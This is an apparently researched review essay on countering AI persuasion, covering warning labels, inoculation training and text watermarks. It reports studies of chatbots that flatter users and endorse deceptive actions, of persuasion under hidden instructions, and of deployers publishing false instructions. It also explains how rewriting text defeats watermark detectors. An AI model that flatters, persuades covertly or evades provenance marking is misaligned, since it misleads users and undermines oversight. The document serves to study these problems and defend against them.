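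In the housing experiment, the general warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). The scale combined four attitude questions with a choice between two charities. In the 15-topic experiment, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, with an interval that just included zero (−0.04 to 6.5). The specific warning reduced it by 3.5 points (0.1 to 6.9).

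Knowing the AI's side apparently added almost nothing, although the intervals are wide enough that the specific warning could be a few points better or worse than the general one. This may be partly because the AI usually argued against what participants had just said they believed, so they could probably tell which side it was on after a message or two. Naming the side might help more with a subtler persuader.

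The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI (the estimated change was −0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from −2.4 to +0.7). This is encouraging because it suggests that people didn't respond by dismissing AI altogether. But neither experiment tested the warning on a chatbot that was giving balanced or corrective information, so the experiments don't show whether it improves discernment. Orchinik and Rand recommend tests on beneficial persuasion.

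### Why 48% and two points can both be right

Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). However, the pooled reduction they report is 2.06 points, which is only about 24% of the average shift of 8.42 points without a warning.

The discrepancy comes from how Orchinik and Rand averaged the results. The pooled analysis has 32 comparisons. Two come from the housing experiment, one for each style of argument, and 30 come from the other experiment, one for each combination of topic and warning. They got the percentage by dividing the warning's effect in each comparison by the shift in the matching control group, then averaging the 32 percentages. They got the figure in points by averaging the raw differences.

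Both averages give more weight to more precise estimates. Measured in points, the two housing comparisons are much more precise than the rest, because each draws on about 1,000 people, while a comparison on a single topic draws on about 54. The pooled reduction of 2.06 points is therefore close to the housing experiment's 1.8. The average shift of 8.42 points apparently reflects the other experiment much more, where shifts were larger. The confidence interval for that average, from 0.5 to 16.3, shows how much the starting amounts varied.

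Suppose an AI shifts opinion by 4 points on housing and by 12 on immigration, and a warning halves both shifts, removing 2 points on housing and 6 on immigration. If the housing estimate gets nine times as much weight because more people discussed housing, the pooled reduction is 2.4 points. The simple average of the original shifts is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30%, even though the warning removed half of the shift on each topic.

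The percentage is therefore the better guide to what happens on a typical topic, and Orchinik and Rand have good reason to put it first. But it is probably less certain than it looks. The lower end of the confidence interval is less than half of the estimate in the housing experiment alone, but more than three-quarters of it for the pooled percentage. One likely cause is that, with about 27 people in each group on each topic, some control groups will move unusually far by chance. Dividing by that inflated shift makes the warning's percentage look larger and its margin of error smaller, so the average gives these topics extra weight.

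Another problem works in the opposite direction. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, even without being persuaded. Since the AI usually argued against people's starting positions, some of the 8.42 points may be this drift, which no warning could prevent. If 2 points were drift, the reduction of 2.06 points would be about 32% of the real persuasion instead of 24%. A reduction of about half, as in the British experiment, is plausible, but the American evidence alone is also consistent with a noticeably smaller one.

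### Warnings about flattery

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its users even when they are wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions were deceptive or illegal. In their experiments with 2,405 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still preferred the flattering AI and trusted it more. In the 2025 preprint of the study, participants called the flattering AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as others said this of an AI that didn't flatter them.

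Legislators have considered such warnings, especially to protect minors. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings with 2,610 people, each of whom described a dispute from their own life. Participants discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

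One group saw no notice, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The most severe banner added that this behaviour has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The AI-only banner had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Both flattery warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their sense that it was objective and their interest in using it again, with effect sizes between 0.11 and 0.18. Neither warning made people feel less understood, validated or cared for, and neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

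Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people see a flattering AI and how much it influences them. Judging by their estimates, the gap seems smaller than the paper's title implies. The milder flattery warning had an estimated effect of 0.08 on people's belief that they were right, and the severe one 0.09. Both effects were in the helpful direction and not much smaller than the 0.11 for perceived objectivity. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. For belief in being right, both warnings' confidence intervals extend to about 0.2, so the data don't rule out a benefit large enough to matter. The evidence of no benefit is stronger for willingness to repair the relationship, where the severe warning's interval stops at 0.09.

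Flattery warnings could therefore have a small effect, but probably not one as large as the 0.25 from the British intent disclosure. The outcomes are too different for a strict comparison. Every participant talked to a flattering AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the flattery's harm a warning might have removed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from Marvel and Ju, who found that warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that flattering AI produces in political discussions.

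This makes it risky to judge a warning by whether people trust the chatbot less. Trust can also rise for bad reasons. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued either for or against conspiracy theories, and the participants who heard arguments in favour reported more trust in AI.

Some advice chatbots may not need a flattery warning. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to a measurably flattering AI before making decisions. On average, the conversations brought their choices closer together and made their answers more accurate on questions that had a right answer. When the researchers made the AI more flattering, the choices converged less. The paper doesn't rule out harm in politics or personal conflicts, but a warning that made people ignore this kind of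 advice could leave them worse off.

### Debunking after the AI's aim is known

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested disclosure on an AI arguing for accurate beliefs. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI then argued against it in conversation. In the first study, with 1,290 participants, the researchers changed one feature of the procedure at a time to see which mattered.

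With the standard procedure, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, from 80.5 to 69.6. When the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, it fell by 9.1 points, and when they presented the conversation as a debate, it fell by 11.9 points. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, in which case belief fell by 3.8 points.

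Costello, Pennycook and Rand caution that only 132 people knew the AI's aim, and that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points, more than half of the original effect. After adjustment for starting belief, the interval for the disclosure's effect ran from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. They put the probability that the AI kept at least half its effect at 97% or more, but a loss of about a third would also be consistent with the data. Debunking therefore probably keeps more of its effect after disclosure than political persuasion does, but the difference may be smaller than the figures of 9.1 and 10.9 suggest.

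Data on trust support the same conclusion. Combining three experiments with 2,594 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that debunking worked better on people who trusted AI more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale. It still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below the mean. If a warning lowered trust by half a step, and the same relationship held, debunking would reduce belief by about 1 point less. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people's existing trust, so this estimate is rough, but it gives little reason to think a mild warning would make accurate corrections useless.

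### Opponents, allies and the strength of the evidence

Warnings may work against a chatbot that opposes the reader's views but fail against one that flatters the reader. Learning that a political chatbot has hidden instructions to influence them gives readers a reason to defend their own views. A flattering chatbot agrees with readers, so they would have to doubt themselves to heed a warning about it. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants tended to see flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others while doubting that it works on them.

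This explanation is probably partly right, but two results don't fit it well. In the British experiment, the intent disclosure increased counterarguing about as much among people who already supported the policy as among those who opposed it. Supporters, too, seem to have minded that someone had sent the chatbot to persuade them. And an AI that argues against a conspiracy theory a person believes is an obvious opponent, yet telling people about its aim didn't stop it from persuading them.

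Another possible explanation is that warnings help people resist arguments, which they can examine, but not the pleasant feeling of being understood. The flattery warnings left that feeling intact, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which flattery from other people affected recipients' behaviour even after they had recognised it as insincere.

The evidence for this is mixed. In the experiments PsyPost describes, flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. If one-sided facts cause these changes, a warning should have helped against political flattery, but it didn't in Marvel and Ju's work. Orchinik and Rand also found no significant variation in the warning's effect across their comparisons, which included emotional appeals, although they had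 limited power to detect any.

The strength of the evidence is the main explanation for the difference between politics and debunking. As Orchinik and Rand point out, contested political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. A reader who learns that a chatbot has been presenting only one side can infer that good arguments are missing, and should discount its case. Many conspiracy theories, however, contradict clear evidence. If someone believes a theory because of a particular document, and the AI shows that the document says something else, the correction is just as good when the AI has openly set out to persuade. The AI's effect dropped sharply when it had to argue without evidence, which supports this explanation.

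It also suggests why flattery is harder to warn against. A reader can discount a one-sided argument about the minimum wage by thinking of the opposing arguments, which they have probably heard. Someone who has described a quarrel to a chatbot has usually given only their own side, and a banner about flattery doesn't supply the other person's. They may trust the chatbot's verdict less but have nothing to replace it with. According to a LessWrong post, *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, Chandra and colleagues at MIT have built a formal model in which even a perfectly rational user who knows the chatbot might be flattering them, and who sees only true information, can spiral into false beliefs.

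On this account, a warning is most useful when people can work out what the chatbot has left out. Warnings would therefore suit political campaigns and product recommendations better than personal advice. For personal advice, Ibrahim and colleagues think it would be better to change the model, for example so that it offers several perspectives or asks questions before it takes sides. But none of these experiments varied both the quality of the evidence and the direction of the argument, and the notices differed. The British card revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, while people in the debunking experiment learned only that the AI would try to change their minds. Testing the same notice on a misleading persuader, an accurate persuader and a flatterer would do much more to settle the question than another test on political topics alone.

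### Habituation and dishonest deployers

All these experiments showed people a notice once, before or during a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notice. Even on first exposure, about a fifth of participants couldn't correctly recall the intent disclosure, despite the ten-second wait. The researchers estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among people who took it in, compared with 6.7 points among all participants in the same analysis. If the 8.6-point reduction held in ordinary use, but only 30% of people took the notice in, the average reduction would be about 2.6 points.

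Participants also had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, whereas a voter who reads that a campaign's chatbot has instructions to change their opinion can close the window. A notice could therefore prevent more persuasion outside the experiment than inside it, if it appears before the conversation and people read it.

Deployers have little incentive to provide such a notice voluntarily. In the British experiment, the notice roughly halved the chatbot's effect. It also made participants consider the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Campaigns with an accurate case would lose influence and reputation too, as would a health agency that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination.

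Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest following the EU's rules on political advertising. Those rules require advertisements to identify their sponsor and, when personal data is used to select an audience, to explain the main criteria. They don't cover chatbots. Applying the same approach to chatbots would mean adding the instructions and their purpose to the AI notice that Article 50 already requires.

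Such a disclosure is only as reliable as the information the deployer provides. A campaign could publish harmless-sounding instructions and run the chatbot on different ones, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor would have to compare the published instructions with those in use. Even this comparison wouldn't catch a slant that a developer had trained into the model, because the instructions might not mention it. Honest notices on some chatbots could also lead people to assume that a chatbot without one has no agenda.

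General warnings avoid most of this problem, because a school, a browser or a news site can show them without the deployer's cooperation. They are also the only kind tested here that could help against a covert influence operation, which would never publish its instructions. But a general warning would have to appear on honest and dishonest chatbots alike, and people would see it so often that they might soon stop reading it. An intent disclosure that appeared only when a chatbot had persuasive instructions would be much rarer, so people would be more likely to notice it.

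## Teaching readers to recognise manipulation in advance

Training should keep helping people after they stop reading the notice beside a chatbot. Psychologists have used essays, browser games, short videos and, more recently, chatbots to teach people to spot manipulation. People usually get better at naming the techniques they have just learned about. Researchers disagree about whether they also get better at telling manipulative content from sound content. The effects tend to fade within weeks.

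### A weakened dose of the argument

Most of this training builds on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original finding that people who had seen weakened arguments against a belief they held later resisted a strong attack on it better than people who had read only supporting arguments or nothing.

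An inoculation usually has two parts: a forewarning and a refutation in advance. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a climate study in which researchers first warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people on the subject, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation before showing it to them. In some versions, participants also practise by writing the refutation themselves. The one-off warnings before a chat contained little beyond the forewarning.

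Refuting a particular claim in advance helps most if the trainer can predict which claim people will meet. Many newer training programmes therefore teach manipulation techniques that are used in many different claims, such as stirring up fear. In the browser game Bad News, players learn six of these techniques by spreading deliberately silly misinformation on a simulated social network.

### Nineteen seconds on Instagram

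van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, tested a very short version outside the laboratory. In February 2025 they ran a 19-second video as an Instagram advertisement, which reached 375,597 people aged 18 to 34 in the UK. It warned viewers that posts may play on their emotions and showed a made-up headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer".

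One to ten days later, the researchers polled users about a fictitious headline. Instagram allows one question with two possible answers, and the choices were fearmongering (correct) and false dilemma. Of the 403 people who answered after watching the video, 59.6% were right, compared with 38.2% of 403 people in a control group, a gain of 21 points (95% confidence interval 14.6 to 28.0). Five months later the gap was 22 points, with correct answers from 66.4% of 244 people in the video group and 44.0% of 432 in the control group.

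The control group did worse than chance. Perhaps many of them didn't know what either term meant, in which case some of the gain could come from learning the word "fearmongering".

The comparison between the groups is a bigger problem. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow random assignment, so the researchers put people born in April, July or October in the control group, which is a sensible substitute. But they polled only people who had watched at least half the video (45,285, or 12% of those reached), and they couldn't apply the same filter to the control group. People who watch half an advertisement about manipulation are probably already more interested in the subject. About 0.9% of them answered the poll, compared with 0.3% of the control group. They were also nearly three times as likely to click a link to learn more. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute this to the video,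 but it could equally reflect the kind of people who watched it.

Self-selection could also explain why the gap showed no sign of shrinking after five months, since learning fades but an existing difference between viewers and non-viewers would remain. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a single simple technique is easy to remember, which may be part of the explanation. They acknowledge that viewers selected themselves, and they don't know whether the same people answered both polls. An earlier YouTube campaign that assigned people at random raised correct answers by only about 5 to 10 points within a day. Its quiz was different, but its estimate is probably closer to the real effect of such a video.

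The method is cheap. At $8.25 per thousand showings, the campaign cost roughly 16 cents for each person who watched half the video. But most people scrolled past it. If the video helped its viewers by 21 points and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain among everyone it reached was about 2.6 points.

The poll also doesn't measure most of what a defence needs to achieve. It had no question about whether people believed the headline or would share it, and neither answer option let them say that nothing was wrong with it. Someone who had learned to see fearmongering everywhere would therefore have got full marks.

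### Separating discernment from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, offers a way to measure the difference. It uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of manipulative headlines that a reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound headlines that the same reader flags. The measure of discernment, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is:

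*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60%, 0.84 for 80%, and −0.84 for 20%. A reader who flags manipulative and sound headlines equally often has a *d′* of zero, however many headlines they flag.

| Reader | Manipulative headlines flagged | Sound headlines flagged | *d′* |
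|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| After training that improves discernment | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |

A test using only manipulative headlines would give both kinds of training the same score, but readers would notice a large difference in ordinary reading. Suppose 5 of the next 100 headlines are manipulative. Before training, a reader catches 3 of them and wrongly flags 19 sound headlines. After either kind of training, the reader catches 4, but after the second kind, the reader also wrongly flags 38 sound headlines.

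Subtracting one percentage from the other often misleads, although it would have worked in this example, where the gap is 40 points both before training and after the training that made readers more suspicious. A reader with the same *d′* of 1.1 who became suspicious enough to flag 95% of manipulative headlines would also flag about 71% of sound ones. The gap would shrink to 24 points, even though the reader could tell the two kinds apart as well as before.

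### The dispute over games

Early evaluations of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, mostly compared average ratings of news items before and after play, which doesn't separate better discernment from greater suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies. Where the true and false items were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham consider this a real problem, because rejecting sound evidence about vaccines can do more harm than believing a far-fetched rumour about phone masts.

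Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), a team that includes leading advocates of inoculation, replied with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both made participants better at telling reliable information from misinformation, without making them more suspicious overall.

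The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly convincing but points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies shared a flaw, such as using false items whose manipulation was unrealistically obvious, adding more such studies would not fix it.

A second large analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 people, reports that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more suspicious overall but no better at telling true information from false. The evidence on inoculation is weaker than the total sample suggests. According to the preprint's supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received inoculation alone, and 2,711 in the extended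 one. The analysis also converted ratings on a scale into yes-or-no answers, and 28% of participants dropped out of the data. Financial incentives improved discernment without adding suspicion, so some people may already have the skill but not bother to use it.

Critics of inoculation also cite *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024). Its experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. The results give reason to worry about spill-over in general, but the experiments did not test the games.

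Overall, the evidence favours a real improvement in discernment, at least on the kind of items the trainers use, though the improvement may well be small on other items. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one form of training helped people identify false statements that argued for delaying climate action (effect size 0.11), but made no difference to their judgement of other statements. Some of the added suspicion in these studies may also come from the tests themselves. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that participants can become more sceptical when a study shows them more false items than true ones.

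### A briefing on the misinformation playbook

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) measured both sides of the problem, using false claims written by an AI. The study first analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to find which persuasion strategies misinformation uses. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%.

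They then taught the results to American adults. Some participants got a full briefing that explained 13 groups of strategies, gave them three claims to practise on, and reminded them that a persuasion strategy doesn't by itself make a claim false. Others got part of the briefing, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Each of the 749 participants rated the believability of 20 claims, 7 true and 13 false, on a scale from 1 to 7.

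In the main result, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which could easily be due to chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims about unfamiliar topics, but barely widened it on familiar ones. Guo and colleagues planned the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar topics in advance, but participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have affected those reports. Belief in true claims was almost the same in every group.

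A secondary measure was slightly more favourable. The chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one rose from 76% to 80%. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, that is an increase in *d′* from about 1.0 to 1.2, roughly a third of the improvement in the example above. The effect may have been modest partly because people rarely applied the lesson. They named a taught strategy in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, though this was three times the rate among people without the briefing.

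The reminder may matter more than it seems. When Guo and colleagues gave the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies without the reminder, it rated true claims lower but not false ones, so its discernment got worse. They didn't detect this problem in people, but they cite a similar result in which inoculating human readers against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when combined with a prompt to consider accuracy.

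### Chatbots as trainers

A chatbot can respond to what a person already believes, which a video can't. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this with 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election, and questioned 4,385 of them again the week after the vote. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the material, which about nine in ten participants discussed with a chatbot and the rest read as an article. A placebo group in each format got neutral material about voting. Everyone then read two real articles promoting rumours about either non-citizen voters or faulty electoral rolls.

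Compared with a placebo, the training lowered agreement with these rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10 immediately, and by 0.20 points after the election. In the placebo group, agreement rose by about 0.19 points after people read the articles, while in the trained group it fell by 0.13. So the training more than cancelled the effect of the articles, but both effects were small.

Agreement with rumours on the topic the training hadn't covered fell further, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 later. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance, but another possible reason is that participants hadn't just read articles promoting those rumours. The experiment mainly measured belief in false rumours and trust in elections, so it can't show whether trained voters would also have dismissed a true report of an electoral error. Trust in the national count rose by 0.16 points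 before the election, but no clear effect remained afterwards.

The article reduced belief in rumours about as well as the chatbot. Only 624 people were assigned to articles, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for either format. Still, the result gives campaigns little reason to pay for chatbot conversations when an article might work as well.

The study by Szabó and colleagues is much smaller but more closely resembles an argument with a persuader. They recruited 65 people and analysed data from 61. In their system, MindFort, a chatbot called Forty first appears to support a misconception, for instance about dental hygiene, and then leads the user to refute it. Each participant also had one lesson in which they read a supportive essay, one in which they wrote their own refutations, and one with no training. Every lesson ended with a polished five-paragraph text that attacked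 the truth and misused citations.

After the attack, people's certainty about the true claim fell by 0.5 points on a 15-point scale if they had trained with the chatbot, and by 2.18 points if they had had no training. A direct comparison of the two was statistically significant, but the overall test across the four conditions was not (p = 0.09). In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, the chatbot's advantage was only 0.32 points, which was also not significant.

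The ranking also depends on the starting point. Certainty fell by 1.35 points with the chatbot and 0.54 with the essay when measured from the beginning of the lesson instead of from just before the attack. The averages for the separate stages don't add up to those for the whole lesson, probably because the researchers removed outliers from each comparison separately. MindFort shows that people will practise with a chatbot, but it doesn't yet show that the chatbot trains them better than an essay does.

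### Decay and boosters

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 42 inoculation studies, 35 of which measured the effect only immediately after training. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants.

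In the first, participants read a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, then saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. The text's protective effect was 0.74 standard deviations when the petition followed immediately. It fell by about half, to 0.38, after 8 days, and then more slowly, to 0.28 after 29 days.

The game Bad News lost its effect faster. Immediately after playing, players rated misleading posts as less reliable, with an effect size of 0.78. Nine days later the effect size was 0.24 and no longer statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a lasting benefit. Videos had a longer-lasting effect. *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary by the animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics, reports that in the last experiment the video still worked after 30 days, and that a 30-second version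 worked as well as one of nearly two minutes.

Some participants had a booster session after about ten days. The climate text's effect at 29 days was 0.28 after one session and 0.48 after two, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For the video, a follow-up reviewing how to spot manipulation preserved the full original effect at 30 days, while repeating the video or renewing the warning preserved about 86%. Up to 60% of participants had dropped out of one experiment by then, so small differences like this one are uncertain.

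In McGuire's theory, inoculation works partly by making people feel threatened, which motivates them to defend themselves. Maertens and colleagues found that people's memory of the training predicted their later resistance better than their motivation did. Repeating the climate text improved memory but not motivation. A second advertisement therefore seems better used to remind people briefly of the lesson than to alarm them again.

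### From headlines to a chatbot with true facts

None of these experiments put trained people in conversation with a chatbot that argued for one side from accurate facts. Two findings give some reason to expect the training to help. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation protected people about as well against arguments it hadn't refuted as against those it had. Participants in the booster experiments also applied what they had learned to unfamiliar examples.

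But those examples still contained the techniques people had learned to look for. Akbulut and colleagues' tests of policy conversations showed that a chatbot can persuade people with hardly any of these techniques. Even a reader who spotted every appeal to fear would find little to flag in such a conversation.

This is more serious than a low success rate. In signal detection terms, if a one-sided argument and a balanced one look the same on the surface, training in surface cues leaves *d′*, the reader's ability to tell them apart, near zero and can only change how suspicious the reader is. Appeals to authority have the same problem. They appear in most false claims, but a chatbot also appeals to authority when it honestly cites a medical journal.

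Training that supplies facts, such as the climate text and the election material, doesn't depend on surface cues and could help people notice what a chatbot leaves out. But it only works for topics that trainers chose in advance, and a chatbot can argue about any topic.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes exposing learners to mild doses of AI flattery and false authority in a course, so that they experience being misled when little is at stake. Komissarov presents this as an untested application of inoculation theory and doubts that formats as brief as a video will be enough. A similar exercise could cover paltering, which means misleading people with a selection of true facts. A chatbot could argue one side of an unfamiliar issue, ask the learner for a verdict, and then reveal the evidence it had held back. This practice might teach people to notice omissions in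 general.

To find out whether such an exercise worked, researchers would have to test it with both a balanced chatbot and a one-sided one, each using only accurate facts. A useful exercise would weaken only the one-sided chatbot's effect.

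## Watermarks, signed records and detectors for text

Software can help identify AI-written text by detecting patterns that no reader would notice. The company that runs the model can hide a watermark in the choice of words, and a publisher or AI company can attach a signed record of the text's origin. Without either, a detector can only judge by the style. Watermarks spread quickly in 2026 because the AI Act requires providers to mark their models' output. They work fairly well on long, unedited text from the big commercial chatbots, much less well on short or edited text, and not at all if whoever runs the model leaves them off.

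### How a green list marks a text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to tilt this choice:

1. Software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
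2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fixed fraction *γ* (gamma) of the tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest.
3. The software adds a small bonus, *δ* (delta), to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks its next token as usual, and the procedure starts again with new lists.

The lists keep changing, so the method doesn't favour the same words throughout the text, and a reader sees nothing odd. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

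A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If the green tokens had a combined chance of 50%, the bonus raises it to 88%. But suppose the model gives one word a 99.9% chance of coming next, as it might when completing the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Even if that word is red and every other word is green, the bonus only lowers its chance to 99.3%. Predictable text therefore carries a much weaker watermark than text with many equally good ways to continue.

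In text written without the key, the share of green tokens should be close to *γ*, as *BiMark* (2025) explains. The detector measures how far the actual count lies above that level, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *G* is the number of green ones. In a passage of 200 tokens with *γ* = 0.5, chance alone would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, *z* is 30 divided by 7.1, or 4.2. With a threshold of 4, the detector reports a watermark. In theory, unmarked text exceeds that threshold about 3 times in 100,000.

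Suppose someone rewrites the passage and the count falls to 115. The score drops to 2.1, too low for the detector to flag it. About 1 in 60 unmarked texts would score that high by chance, so a threshold low enough to catch the rewritten passage would also flag many human-written texts.

Scattered changes to a quarter of the words can disturb half of the tokens, because each replacement word has only an even chance of being green and also changes the lists for the next token. This is enough to lower the expected number of green tokens from 130 to 115. A longer text can make up for some of the loss. A text needs about 180 tokens to reach a score of 4 at the original strength, and about 710 at the weakened strength.

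*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the *z*-score produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. Repetition is one likely reason. If a contract repeats the phrase "terms and conditions" 20 times, the phrase's tokens have the same colours every time, and a simple count treats one coincidence as 20 independent ones. To deal with this, *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) counts each combination of token and context only once in its tests of seven text watermarks, and calculates exact probabilities instead of using a bell-curve approximation. Even then, the guaranteed false-positive rate depends on the assumption that the lists for different contexts are independent.

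### Tournament sampling in Gemini and Claude

The green bonus slightly distorts the model's choices by making red tokens less likely than they would otherwise be. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, leaves the probabilities unchanged on average. Google has used it in Gemini's consumer products since that year, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

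*MirrorMark* (2026) describes how SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a token with a 60% chance fills about 60% of the places. It pairs the candidates at random and computes a value for each from the secret key and the preceding tokens. The candidate with the higher value in each pair advances to another round, with new values, until one token remains and the model writes it.

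Suppose a model would write "begin" 60% of the time and "start" 40% of the time, and the tournament has only one match. Each word has an equal chance of getting the value 0 or 1, and a coin toss settles ties. Both candidates are "begin" in 36% of draws and "start" in 16%, so the two words compete in the remaining 48%. In some contexts "begin" has the higher value and wins all of these matches, which raises its chance to 84%, while in others it loses them all and its chance falls to 36%. Over many contexts it wins half of them, so its average chance is 36 + 24 = 60%, the model's original probability. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the proof that the average matches the original probability for any number of rounds.

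Someone with the key can still detect the pattern. When two different words compete, the winner has a value of 1 three times out of four, while an arbitrary word has a value of 1 only half the time. The detector averages the values over all tokens and rounds and checks whether the result is too high to be chance. If both candidates are the same word, choosing between them adds no signal, so this method also works less well on predictable text.

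The default version has 30 rounds, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). Simulating every round would take about a billion candidates for each token, so the software calculates the final probabilities directly. When a context repeats, the software leaves the next token unmarked, because otherwise it would keep favouring the same word there.

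Google tested the watermark's effect on quality by applying it to part of Gemini's traffic, in an evaluation of nearly 20 million responses. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't differ significantly from those for unmarked text. This is good evidence that watermarking doesn't spoil the writing, although ratings of ordinary answers might not reveal a small loss in specialised work.

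OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain. It builds on Gumbel-max, an older technique in which the key and the context fully determine each word, so the same context tends to produce the same word. textGrain restores some of the randomness, and a preset budget controls how much. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) concludes that this makes the text less repetitive but weakens the watermark's signal.

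### How often detectors find the mark

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) summarises test results for textGrain that OpenAI published in October 2026. With a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. Detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

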